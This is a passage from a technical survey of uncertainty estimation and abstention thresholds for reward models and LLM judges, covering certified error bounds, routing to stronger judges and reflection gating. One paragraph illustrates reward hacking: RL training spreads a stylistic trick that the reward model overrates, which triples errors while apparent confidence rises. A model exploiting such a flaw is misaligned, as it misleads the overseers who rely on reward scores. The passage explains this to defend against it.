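But in addition to changing the uncertainty estimate, the clustered version gives each reward model its own tolerance, tuned on 13 handwritten prompts, and replaces the scores with cluster ranks. Running the same clustering with one fixed uncertainty for every response would show what dropout contributes. Taking more than four dropout samples didn't improve the results, so estimating the variances precisely seems unimportant.

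### What a fair comparison would need

*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that nobody can observe the true epistemic uncertainty of an input, so researchers judge estimates by how useful they are. They usually test whether accuracy rises as the model rejects uncertain cases and whether the signal detects inputs unlike the training data. Only the first test gives direct evidence about abstention. Lou and colleagues used arithmetic as unfamiliar material, and their models were more uncertain about it, but a signal could detect arithmetic perfectly without showing which verdicts on it are wrong.

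The most important requirement is to hold the verdicts fixed, because an ensemble may be more accurate than a single model before it abstains on any pair, which would raise its accuracy-coverage curve even if its disagreement were useless. The evaluator should take the verdicts from the ensemble's average scores, or from the average of the diffusion samples, and rank those same verdicts separately by the margin between the averages, by the spread of the score difference, and by the ratio of the two. If the ratio does no better than the margin, the spread adds nothing. The evaluator should also test whether one larger model with a plain margin would have been a better use of the same computing budget.

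The test pairs should include cases where the signals ought to differ. Pairs with several human votes would test aleatoric uncertainty, and translated or unusual text would test epistemic uncertainty. The Hard pairs of RM-Bench would show whether any signal detects confident errors caused by style. Judges' own signals should be tested the same way, including the log-odds of the verdict token and whether the verdict stays the same when the responses are swapped, as should the Gaussian-process uncertainty that Xu and colleagues use to decide when to consult a judge.

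The test also has to be large, because a reward model will answer mostly the same pairs under any two reasonable signals. Suppose it answers 1,000 pairs under each signal, and 100 of each set are not in the other. If it gets 80% of one signal's 100 right and 70% of the other's, selective accuracy differs by one percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. Detecting this difference reliably would take around 3,000 answered pairs, and more if several pairs share a prompt.

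RMB has over 18,000 pairs, which is enough for this comparison. Wang, He and colleagues already have 32 sampled rewards for every response they tested on it, so they could add the missing margin baseline by averaging each response's samples and sorting the pairs by the difference between the averages.

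## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Whichever confidence signal a system uses, it needs a threshold for abstaining. One method is to plot the accuracy-coverage curve on a labeled test set and take the lowest threshold at which the error rate among answered pairs meets the target. The error rate on new pairs then tends to exceed the target, because the chosen threshold did well on the test set partly by luck. Several procedures correct for this, and they differ in how much coverage they give up and in what they guarantee.

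### Why a threshold read off a curve disappoints

Suppose the target error rate is 10% and the true rate at some threshold is 11%. On 200 answered pairs, the measured rate would still be 10% or lower about 38% of the time. Someone choosing a threshold from a curve checks many and keeps the lowest one that passes, so there are many chances for one with too high an error rate to pass by luck. Neighboring thresholds share most of their pairs, so these chances overlap, but they all bias the choice toward a threshold that is too low.

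Bacellar (2026), in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, measured the effect on a search system that collects passages for questions that need several pieces of evidence. The task is question answering, but the threshold problem is the same as in reward modeling. The system fails on a question if any needed passage is missing from its top five results, which happened on 40.7% of 1,000 questions. Bacellar split the questions in half at random 2,000 times, each time choosing a threshold on one half and measuring the failure rate among answered questions on the other.

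| Target failure rate | Read off the curve: missed target | Coverage | Certified: missed target | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56.1% | 79.5% | 6.3% | 64.1% |
| 25% | 60.7% | 67.5% | 7.3% | 42.2% |
| 20% | 64.0% | 51.4% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| 15% | 67.3% | 35.4% | 3.9% | 0.8% |

A threshold whose true failure rate equaled the target would miss the target on about half of the splits, because the test half is noisy too. The naive rule missed more often than that at every target. The certified rule, which the next two subsections explain, missed on fewer than the 10% of splits it allows. With only about 500 questions for choosing a threshold, it lost much of its coverage at strict targets. At a 15% target, it found no acceptable threshold in 93.3% of splits and answered nothing in those splits.

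### Certifying one threshold

A certificate needs a calibration set, a collection of labeled pairs that played no part in training the model or fitting its confidence signal. Fix a threshold before looking at the labels, then count the accepted pairs, n, and the errors among them, k. If the pairs are independent, k follows a binomial distribution, and the upper bound on the error rate is

the largest rate R for which P(k or fewer errors in n pairs, at error rate R) ≥ δ.

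δ is the highest acceptable probability that the true rate exceeds the bound. With δ = 5%, the bound holds for at least 95% of calibration sets.

The calculation is simplest when the model makes no errors on the accepted pairs. If its true error rate were 5%, it would judge n accepted pairs correctly with probability 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 pairs and 4.8% for 59, so 59 accepted pairs without an error are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. With one error, the requirement rises to 93 pairs, and with two, to 124. Only accepted pairs count, so at 60% coverage it takes about 100 labeled pairs to get 59.

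With so few pairs, a good model often fails the test. A model with a true error rate of 2% would get all 59 right only 30% of the time. With 500 accepted pairs, the same model would pass about 97% of the time, because the test would allow up to 16 errors.

A calibration set should include only one pair per prompt, because treating pairs that share a prompt as independent would make the bound too low.

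### Correcting for the search

Nobody knows in advance which threshold to test, and testing many on one calibration set makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of tests. With ten thresholds listed in advance, each test must use 0.5% instead of 5%, and the number of error-free pairs needed rises from 59 to 104.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 procedure, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, uses a binary search to reduce the number of tests. It tests a threshold in the middle of the sorted confidence scores, then moves to a lower one if the bound meets the target and a higher one if it doesn't. A search over 500 scores takes nine steps, so each test uses δ/9. This is the certified rule in Bacellar's table, with δ = 10%.

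*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies fixed-sequence testing, which doesn't divide δ, to language models that judge pairs of responses.

1. List the thresholds from strictest to most permissive before looking at the labels.
2. Compute the upper bound at the strictest threshold, using the full δ.
3. If the bound is no higher than the target, move to the next threshold and repeat.
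4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The search can end on a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target only if the first such threshold in the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds even if the error rate doesn't rise steadily as the threshold falls, although a temporary rise may end the search early and reduce coverage.

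The first threshold on the list can't be too strict. Ten accepted pairs without an error give a bound of 21% at δ = 10%, so a search that started there with a 10% target would stop immediately. Bacellar also tried fixed-sequence testing, skipping thresholds that left fewer than 30 questions to answer. This method covered 49% and 71% of questions at targets of 25% and 30%, more than the binary search did. The measured failure rate for fixed-sequence testing exceeded the target in 13–21% of splits, though noise in the test halves accounts for some of that.

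Jung and colleagues tested their procedure on pairs of summaries with human preference labels. They wanted the judge to agree with the human majority on at least 90% of answered pairs, allowed a 10% chance of missing that target (δ = 10%), and drew 1,000 random splits with 500 calibration pairs each. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, a threshold read directly off the calibration data met the target in 47.5% of splits at 57.7% coverage. Fixed-sequence testing met it in 90.8% of splits at 55.7% coverage. The system with fixed-sequence testing also used two other judges, so the 2-point drop in coverage doesn't isolate the effect of the guarantee.

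Another approach was to trust the judge's own confidence and answer whenever it was at least 90%. This covered 89.6% of pairs but met the target in only 42.0% of splits.

The guarantee holds for any confidence signal, but with a poor signal fewer pairs clear the threshold. Jung and colleagues therefore prompt the judge five times, each time with example choices from a different annotator, and average its probabilities. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this raised GPT-4-turbo's AUROC (how well its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones) from 0.642 to 0.723 and cut its expected calibration error from 21.7% to 9.5%.

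### SCOPE: asking the judge in both orders

Language model judges often favor a response because of its position. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) combines a correction for this bias with a threshold rule meant to hold the error rate at a level the user picks. Computing the confidence signal takes four steps.

1. Show the judge the two responses and read off the probability it gives to response 1.
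2. Swap the responses and read off the probability of response 1 again.
3. Average the two probabilities to get p.
4. Choose response 1 if p is above 50% and response 2 if it is below, and take the entropy −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) as the uncertainty.

A judge that gives response 1 a probability of 90% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second has an average of 75% and an entropy of 0.56. If it gives 90% and 10%, it prefers whichever response comes first, so the average is 50% and the entropy is at its maximum of 0.69. Entropy depends only on how far the average is from 50%, so it ranks pairs exactly as the absolute log-odds of the average would, and the improvement comes from querying the judge a second time with the order swapped.

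The effect of averaging on the signal depends on the judge. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations with human preferences, AUROC rose from 0.704 to 0.777 for Qwen2.5-14B but only from 0.741 to 0.744 for Llama-3.1-70B. For Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically to judge pairs, AUROC fell slightly on two of three benchmarks. Averaging also changes some verdicts, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on RewardBench before any abstention from 75.7% to 80.7%.

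#### The threshold rule

For a target error rate α, SCOPE uses the most permissive threshold that satisfies

errors + 1 ≤ α × accepted pairs

on the calibration set. It is the naive rule with one imaginary error added. With 500 accepted pairs and a 10% target, the naive rule tolerates 50 errors and SCOPE tolerates 49. The binomial test at 95% confidence would tolerate 38.

#### Results

Badshah and colleagues sampled 2,000 pairs without ties from each of three benchmarks, used half for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The table shows results for a 10% target. With the fixed cut-off, which isn't calibrated, the judge answers when its stated confidence is high enough. The naive rule sets the threshold using the calibration half.

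| Benchmark and judge | Error, answering all | Fixed cut-off: coverage / error | Naive: coverage / error | SCOPE: coverage / error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Qwen 7B | 26.9% | 90.7% / 25.1% | 10.2% / 11.6% | 24.6% / 9.7% |
| MT-Bench, Qwen 14B | 24.8% | 95.3% / 23.1% | 56.6% / 12.4% | 50.4% / 9.8% |
| MT-Bench, Qwen 32B | 21.7% | 93.3% / 20.0% | 42.6% / 10.3% | 50.2% / 9.9% |
| MT-Bench, Llama 70B | 24.5% | 80.9% / 18.4% | 39.6% / 10.2% | 54.3% / 9.8% |
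| RewardBench, Qwen 7B | 24.3% | 89.4% / 21.1% | 43.0% / 10.1% | 59.4% / 9.9% |
| RewardBench, Qwen 14B | 15.0% | 96.8% / 14.0% | 82.7% / 10.1% | 89.2% / 9.9% |
| RewardBench, Qwen 32B | 12.0% | 96.4% / 10.3% | 95.7% / 10.1% | 98.3% / 9.8% |
| RewardBench, Llama 70B | 13.4% | 84.5% / 9.4% | 87.2% / 10.1% | 93.5% / 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, Qwen 7B | 24.9% | 90.3% / 22.4% | 29.7% / 10.3% | 43.0% / 9.9% |
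| Chatbot Arena, Qwen 14B | 22.1% | 95.8% / 20.4% | 53.0% / 11.4% | 46.6% / 9.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, Qwen 32B | 21.9% | 93.7% / 20.1% | 53.2% / 10.2% | 55.1% / 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, Llama 70B | 19.8% | 81.5% / 14.5% | 56.5% / 10.1% | 58.3% / 9.9% |

In all twelve rows, SCOPE's average error stayed below 10% while the naive rule's was above 10%. SCOPE also covered more pairs in ten of them, up to 2.4 times as many.

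The extra coverage comes entirely from querying the judge twice, whereas the two baselines used the judge's probability from a single order. SCOPE's threshold rule can't add coverage. On the same signal, every threshold that satisfies it also satisfies the naive rule, so the naive rule would always cover at least as many pairs.

A comparison with *Trust or Escalate* has a similar flaw. On MT-Bench, its procedure covered 17–23% of pairs, while SCOPE covered 25–54%. But Badshah and colleagues ran the *Trust or Escalate* procedure with a confidence signal based on the votes of five simulated annotators. That signal takes only three values, so there were almost no thresholds to choose from. *Trust or Escalate* itself averages probabilities, which avoids such large blocks of ties.

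Random label mistakes in the calibration set make SCOPE abstain more often. Flipping 5% of the calibration labels cut Qwen 7B's coverage on MT-Bench from 24.8% to 5.9%, while its true error rate fell from 9.8% to 4.6%. The rule counts a correct verdict with a flipped label as an error, so a 10% limit on apparent errors allows a real error rate of only about 5%. With 20% of the labels flipped, coverage was close to zero for every judge. Systematic mistakes, such as those made by annotators who share the judge's bias toward long answers, could instead cause the rule to miss errors.

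#### What SCOPE promises

The theorem in *SCOPE* states that, averaged over many calibration sets, the expected number of accepted errors is at most α times the expected number of accepted pairs. The error rate from a single calibration set can still exceed α. With Skywork-Critic on MT-Bench, the error rate averaged 9.8% across splits with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so nearly half the splits probably exceeded 10%. *Trust or Escalate* offers a more useful guarantee to a developer who calibrates once, because it limits the chance that the chosen threshold has an error rate above α.

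Even the average guarantee is false in general. SCOPE takes its rule from *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025), and both proofs assume that a new pair's expected loss at the chosen threshold equals the average loss over the calibration pairs and the new pair together. But the rule fits the threshold to the calibration pairs, so their error rate at that threshold will tend to be lower than the new pair's. The same selection effect makes the naive rule fail.

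Conformal methods, which derive guarantees from a calibration set without assuming a particular distribution, can avoid this problem when the loss moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. The error rate among answered pairs doesn't meet this condition, because it can go up or down as the threshold rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that how far the error rate exceeds the target then depends on how much the threshold shifts when one calibration example is removed.

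*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) gives an exact counterexample to the LEC rule. In the counterexample, the most confident 10% of a model's verdicts are right, the next 10% wrong, the next 40% right and the last 40% wrong. With 25 calibration examples and a 20% target, the rule's error rate is 20.8%. In tests on question answering, the rule exceeded its target in 21 of 60 settings, but variation between splits could readily explain all but four of these.

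The counterexample exceeds the target only slightly, and SCOPE's measured averages stayed under it. The rule may well be adequate in practice, but it lacks the claimed proof. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee for m thresholds listed in advance, under which any excess over the target shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log m / n), where n is the number of calibration examples.

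Wang, Ye and colleagues repair the average guarantee by first certifying a safe threshold on separate data and then relaxing it by a limited amount. The repair reduces coverage a lot. With Qwen2.5-32B on a set of common-sense questions and a 20% target error rate, the repaired rule answered 77.5% of the questions with 7.8% errors, while the LEC rule answered nearly all with 16.0% errors. Fixed-sequence testing belongs to a family of tests that give a high-probability guarantee. Tests from this family answered more questions than the repaired rule in 51 of 60 settings and also give a stronger guarantee about the threshold actually in use, so fixed-sequence testing is the better default.

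### The same rules on a score margin

All these rules need only a confidence ranking and a record of which verdicts were wrong, so they apply directly to a scalar reward model. The developer sorts the calibration pairs by margin, counts the accepted pairs and errors at each candidate threshold, and applies the chosen test. For a Bradley-Terry model, the entropy of σ(margin) falls as the margin grows, so SCOPE's rule would select the same pairs whether it used entropy or margin. A scalar model also scores each response separately, which makes the second query unnecessary.

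The hypothetical model from the first section answers 600 of 1,000 pairs and gets 90 of them wrong, a measured error rate of 15%. SCOPE's rule would accept the model's threshold for any target error rate of at least 91/600, or 15.2%. The exact binomial bound at 95% confidence is 17.6% if the developer fixed the threshold in advance, and 19.1% if the threshold was one of ten candidates and the developer divided δ among them.

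The certificate may be worthless for small test sets. In the ten-pair example, the seven pairs with the largest margins include one error, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 52%.

Badshah and colleagues tested only judges, so no one has yet measured how much coverage a scalar reward model would keep at a given target error rate. Retraining the reward model also voids the guarantee.

### Fixing the coverage instead

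A team with a fixed budget for human review instead knows its coverage in advance and wants the fewest errors. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues, 2026; first released in May 2025) solves this problem for a ranker that is already trained.

A pair's risk is the expected loss of the ranker's verdict, given everything known about the pair. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the risk cut-off described earlier is optimal when the ranker chooses at random which pairs exactly at the cut-off to answer. If 74% of pairs fall below the cut-off and 12% are exactly at it, the ranker must answer a random half of the tied pairs to reach 80% coverage. The proof assumes that the loss stays the same when the two items swap places.

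The true risk is unknown, so their algorithm, BALToR, works with an estimate.

1. Estimate the probability of each outcome (first item better, second item better, tie) for every pair in a calibration set.
2. Turn these probabilities into an estimated risk.
3. Sort the estimates and set the cut-off so that the target share of calibration pairs falls below it.
4. Answer new pairs whose estimated risk is within the cut-off.

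The confidence measures proposed for step 2 are the highest probability, the gap between the two highest, and the entropy. With only two outcomes, all three put the pairs in the same order, which for a Bradley-Terry model is the order of the score margins. When a tie is a third possible outcome, the orders can differ. For example, a pair with probabilities of 50%, 48% and 2% ranks above one with 46%, 27% and 27% by highest probability, but below it by gap. If all mistakes are equally bad and the probabilities are accurate, the highest probability is the right measure, because the risk of a mistake is one minus that probability.

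Step 3 uses no labels, so a developer who ranks pairs by margin can set the threshold for 80% coverage from unlabeled pairs, which are easy to collect. With 500 of them, coverage on new pairs would typically land within about two points of the target. This method doesn't limit the error rate, however. On a difficult set, a reward model that answers only the 80% of pairs with the largest margins might still get a quarter of those wrong, and checking that requires labels.

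### New pairs have to resemble the calibration pairs

Every rule in this section assumes that new pairs come from the same source as the calibration pairs. Conformal methods require exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration pairs and the new pair would not change their joint probability. The binomial tests need the slightly stronger condition that the pairs are independent draws from one distribution.

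Badshah and colleagues show that the error rate can exceed its target when the condition fails. They calibrated a threshold for Qwen 32B on RewardBench with a 10% error target and applied it to Chatbot Arena, where the judge answered 97.7% of pairs and got 20.3% of them wrong. When they applied a Chatbot Arena threshold to RewardBench, the error rate was 3.8%, but coverage was only 71.3%, compared with 98.2% using RewardBench's own threshold. A threshold calibrated on MT-Bench met the target on Chatbot Arena, with a 9.0% error rate.

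Training a language model against the reward model breaks the condition in a particularly harmful way, because training favors responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. For example, a stylistic trick might add several points to a response's score without improving the response. Pairs in which exactly one response uses the trick would then always pass the threshold, and the reward model would pick the better response in only half of them. In this example, the system answers half of all other pairs and gets 8% of those answers wrong.

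| | Responses using the trick | Coverage | Error among answered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At calibration | 1% | 51% | 9.6% |
| After training | 40% | 74% | 35% |

At calibration, the trick is rare enough that the threshold still meets a 10% error target. After training, the error rate is more than three times the target, although neither the reward model nor the threshold has changed. Coverage has also risen, so anyone monitoring the system without fresh labels would think the reward model had become more confident and more useful.

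The remedy is to label a random sample of answered pairs from the current language model at intervals during training, and to recalibrate when errors exceed the certified limit. Each check can give the wrong result by chance, so a guarantee that covers the entire training run requires dividing δ among the checks.

An overall guarantee also doesn't apply to each subgroup separately. A model that gets every pair involving dangerous requests wrong can still meet a 10% target if those pairs make up 5% of the answered pairs and its error rate on the rest is 5%. A guarantee for dangerous requests needs its own calibration sample, with at least 59 answered pairs involving such requests to certify an error rate below 5%.

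## What is done with the pairs left unanswered

A reward model that abstains on uncertain pairs is more accurate on the pairs it answers, but the user often needs verdicts on the others as well. The system can pass those pairs to a stronger judge or to people, or have the same model reason for longer. If the pairs are training data, a developer can drop them. Abstention helps only if one of these options gives better results than using the reward model's own uncertain verdicts.

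### The accuracy of the combined system

Let c be coverage, s selective accuracy, and f the fallback's accuracy on the deferred pairs. Then

combined accuracy = c × s + (1 − c) × f.

The hypothetical model from the first section answers 60% of pairs with 85% accuracy, so its combined accuracy is 0.51 + 0.4f. A fallback that gets 75% of the deferred pairs right gives 81%, compared with 76% for the model alone. Tossing a coin gives 71%. The break-even point is 62.5%, which is the model's own accuracy on the pairs it declined. If d stands for that accuracy,

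gain over the reward model alone = (1 − c) × (f − d).

The value of f is easy to overestimate because pairs that are hard for the reward model tend to be hard for the fallback too. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured this using the decision model Jev, with GPT-6 as the fallback. Jev's confidence was at least 0.9 on 3,744 of 4,850 items, and it got 94.7% of those right. On the other 1,106 items, Jev got 67.7% right and GPT-6 got 75.0%, so the combination scores 90.2% overall. GPT-6's accuracy on all 4,850 items is 90.0%, and using that figure as f would have predicted 93.6% for the combination.

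The combination also beat GPT-6 alone, but by only 0.2 points. This happens when the first model is more accurate than the fallback on the pairs it keeps. The larger benefit was that the combination cost about a third as much as GPT-6 alone.

A fallback can't correct errors that both models make. On the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the two would therefore give at most 335 correct verdicts, or 95.7%.

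### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as the fallback. Their first stage reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs a single estimate of the difference in their scores. They built it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it on 6,766 preference pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, showing the responses in each pair in both orders.

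The last layer of the model is an approximate Gaussian process, which can estimate how far a new pair lies from the training data.

1. The language model turns the pair into a vector, and fixed random functions turn that into a list of features φ.
2. A weighted sum of the features gives the raw score difference g.
3. After training, one more pass over the training pairs produces a matrix Σ, which is small in the directions that those pairs covered well.
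4. The uncertainty is u = √(1 + 10 × φᵀΣφ), and the final score difference is g/u.

u is close to 1 for a pair like those in training and grows as pairs become less similar to them. The training procedure limits how much one of the model's final layers can stretch distances, so that distances between vectors remain meaningful. The system sends a pair to DeepSeek-R1 if u, averaged over both orders of the responses, exceeds a threshold.

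The only routing baseline is to send the same number of pairs at random. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Threshold on u | RM-Bench: pairs sent | By uncertainty | At random | RewardBench: pairs sent | By uncertainty | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None sent | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| 1.45 | 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 | 1.9% | 88.0 | 87.2 |
| 1.40 | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
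| 1.35 | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| 1.30 | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| All sent | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 |

At the lowest threshold, routing uncertain pairs to the judge achieves 69% of the possible improvement on RM-Bench with 44% of the judge calls, and 86% on RewardBench with 43%. On the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, this routing raises accuracy from 44.9% to 65.3%. Random routing reaches 59.1%, and the judge alone reaches 78.9%.

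Much of the uncertainty router's advantage on RM-Bench could come from recognizing the type of task. The first stage was trained on general assistant conversations, and DeepSeek-R1 beats it by 36 points on mathematics and 34 on code but by less than one point on safety, which accounts for a third of the prompts. A router that never sent safety pairs to DeepSeek-R1 and picked randomly among the rest would have an expected accuracy of 81.1% with the same number of calls, which is most of the way from 77.1% to the uncertainty router's 81.9%. Xu and colleagues don't give the number of calls per domain, which would show how much of the gain comes from choosing well within a domain.

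The RewardBench results are better evidence that the router also selects within a task. In the Chat section, the combination reached 98.3% accuracy, above both the first stage (95.8%) and the judge (95.5%). Random selection within the section would probably not beat both.

#### Time costs

Evaluating all of RM-Bench took 518 seconds without the judge, 3,007 seconds when the most uncertain 44.1% of pairs were sent to it, and 5,642 seconds when every pair was sent. Sending a random 44.1% took 2,615 seconds, so judge calls took about 19% longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, apparently because the judge's reasoning is longer on uncertain pairs. The corresponding times on RewardBench were 107, 609 and 1,113 seconds, and random routing took 541 seconds.

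Uncertainty routing is still more accurate than random routing for a given amount of time. It reached 89.2% on RewardBench in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

#### Training a language model with the router

Xu and colleagues then used the router in reinforcement learning. For each of 19,456 prompts, the language model wrote four responses, making six pairs to compare. The first stage supplied the score difference for familiar pairs. DeepSeek-R1 judged the rest, and its verdict counted as a score difference of +2, 0 or −2. A difference of +2 corresponds to 88% confidence on the logistic scale.

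| Comparisons sent to the judge | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, length-controlled | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| 6.6% by uncertainty | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| 6.4% at random | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| 9.0% by uncertainty | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| 9.3% at random | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| 18.3% by uncertainty | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
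| 17.5% at random | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Uncertainty routing beats random routing in eight of the nine comparisons, but the differences are small, and the published intervals on Arena-Hard are about two points either way. At the two lower rates, random routing did worse on Arena-Hard than using no judge. This is probably noise, because the judge is much more accurate than the first stage. Before this training, the language model scored 24.5% on Arena-Hard, so most of the improvement came from the training itself.

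### Why not route on closeness?

The same model also produces a margin, the size of g/u, but Xu and colleagues chose not to route pairs by how close they are. They argue that a small g reflects aleatoric uncertainty, where people's preferences are divided and a judge can do little to help, while a large u reflects epistemic uncertainty, which a judge that generalizes better can help with.

The argument is sound for pairs on which people really are divided. Take the perfect reward model described earlier, which matches 65% of labels on the half of pairs with the smallest margins. A second annotator from the same population would match the first one's label on only about 56% of those pairs, because either of them may hold the minority view. Sending the pairs to one more person would therefore lower measured accuracy, and a large panel's majority vote would only equal the model's 65%. This also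 limits what a developer can gain by escalating WildReward's low-margin pairs to stronger models or people, as Peng and colleagues suggest.

The argument is much weaker for tasks with checkable answers. When a reward model scores two proofs almost equally, the scores usually don't show which one is correct, but a judge that works through the steps can often identify it. DeepSeek-R1 gets 95.7% of RM-Bench's mathematics pairs right, so nearly all of them can be settled.

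Xu and colleagues don't test the margin as a routing signal in either the main experiments or the appendix, but their published correlations suggest that it would be a strong alternative to uncertainty. On their conference poster, they report a rank correlation between uncertainty and a correct verdict of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. At the first stage's accuracy, these correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.69 and 0.64. Bell-shaped margins from an equally accurate model would reach about 0.84 and 0.67. The 0.67 for RM-Bench is probably too high, because style bias produces wide margins in favor of the wrong response on the Hard pairs.

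AUROC measures how well a signal identifies all of the first stage's errors, but a router only has to identify the ones the judge will correct. A signal with a lower AUROC could therefore be better for routing, so the direct comparison is still worth running. It would take little extra work, since the model already outputs both numbers.

### Asking the same model to think again

*CAMEL*, by Zhu and colleagues, fine-tunes Qwen3-14B to give a verdict in a single token. If the gap in log-probability between the two verdict tokens is at least 5, that verdict stands. Otherwise the same model writes a reflection and then gives a final verdict.

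To keep the model from simply defending its first answer, the training data include every pair twice, once with the first verdict forced to A and once with it forced to B. The reward depends only on the final verdict. Forcing the first verdict seems to make little difference. When the model reflects on every pair, its average accuracy over three benchmarks is 82.9% if it was trained with forced verdicts and 82.7% if it was trained without them.

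| Benchmark | No reflection | Threshold of 5 | Reflection on every pair | Pairs reflected on at 5 | Average tokens per pair at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.5% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 32.7% | 298 |
| RM-Bench | 74.8% | 81.9% | 84.2% | 41.3% | 505 |
| JudgeBench | 65.2% | 69.1% | 71.6% | 66.1% | 1,114 |

The last two columns come from an appendix that gives different accuracies (94.2%, 84.9% and 67.1%) at the same threshold. The appendix probably weights or selects the pairs differently. For example, its JudgeBench counts imply about 620 pairs instead of 350.

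Zhu and colleagues don't include a random baseline, but we can make a rough estimate from the table. Reflecting on a random 41.3% of RM-Bench pairs should give about 78.7% accuracy. Selecting pairs by margin improves on random selection by around three points on RM-Bench and about one on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, random selection should give 69.4%, slightly more than selecting by margin did, so the margin seems to be little help in choosing which JudgeBench pairs to reconsider.

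The closest pairs also take the most tokens, as they did for DeepSeek-R1. On RewardBench, reflections average about 1,025 tokens at a threshold of 3. Raising the threshold to 7 adds clearer pairs and lowers the average to about 755.

#### Errors above the threshold

A log-odds of 5 corresponds to 99.3% confidence, so verdicts above the threshold should be wrong less than 1% of the time. They were wrong 3.0% of the time on RewardBench, 12.5% on RM-Bench and 22.9% on JudgeBench. Verdicts below the threshold were wrong 19.0%, 37.3% and 42.9% of the time, so the margin still separates more accurate verdicts from less accurate ones, although the threshold of 5 can't be read as a probability.

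When Zhu and colleagues forced the model to reflect on these confident errors, it corrected 10 of 61 on RewardBench, 8 of 48 on JudgeBench and 385 of 877 on RM-Bench. Two of their examples show that similar mistakes can fall on either side of the threshold. The model first preferred a refusal to a question about building a weapon in the game Minecraft, with a margin of 0.13, and reflection reversed that preference. It also preferred a refusal to a question about demolishing an old building on the user's own land, but the margin was 5.62, too high to trigger reflection. When reflection was forced on this pair, the model repeated the mistake.

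#### When reasoning makes things worse

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, built a similar model with two confidence signals. One is the gap between the probabilities of A and B. The other falls as more probability goes to tokens that aren't verdicts. The model starts reasoning only if both signals are low. The 8-billion-parameter version averages 84.3% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 84.2% when it always reasons and 77.6% when it never does. Compared with always reasoning, it uses 22.5% fewer tokens and cuts the average time per pair from 26 to 19 seconds.

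Reasoning also overturned correct fast verdicts. In 700 JudgeBench judgments, it fixed 180 mistakes and introduced 127 new ones. It did much better on RM-Bench, fixing 952 and introducing 331. In the formula, f isn't far above d on JudgeBench, even though the reasoning mode is more accurate overall. A signal that predicted whether reasoning would help, instead of whether the fast verdict was wrong, could avoid many of the new mistakes.

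### A plain score margin as the gate

The verdict-token margin comes from a judge, and Xu and colleagues' uncertainty comes from a specially built pairwise model. Li and colleagues also tried the simplest option, which is to use the score margin of an ordinary scalar reward model. They scored pairs with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and sent those with a margin below 4 to GPT-6. They had chosen this cut-off on 96 labeled pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench.

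On 1,340 RewardBench pairs, the reward model answered 76.4% and left the rest to GPT-6, and the combination was 2.84 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone. On 270 JudgeBench pairs, the reward model answered 33.7%, and the combination was 6.67 points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. This is 18 more errors, all from the 91 pairs the reward model answered, so it was right on at most 80% of them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its accuracy should be at least 98% on pairs with a margin of 4 or more.

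So the same cut-off helped on one kind of pair and hurt badly on another. A pooled result would have hidden this, because RewardBench supplied 83% of the pairs. Jev's confidence was safer. With a cut-off of 0.9, its combination gained 1.27 points on RewardBench and lost 0.74 on JudgeBench.

Li and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off separately for each workload. They run both models on about 100 labeled pairs and simulate the combination at each cut-off. They then choose the most permissive cut-off at which they can be 95% confident that the combination scores no more than two points below the fallback. Requiring that confidence, instead of relying on the measured difference alone, reduced the risk of a larger loss from about 45% to about 5%. Setting a separate cut-off for each workload reduced it to under 1%.

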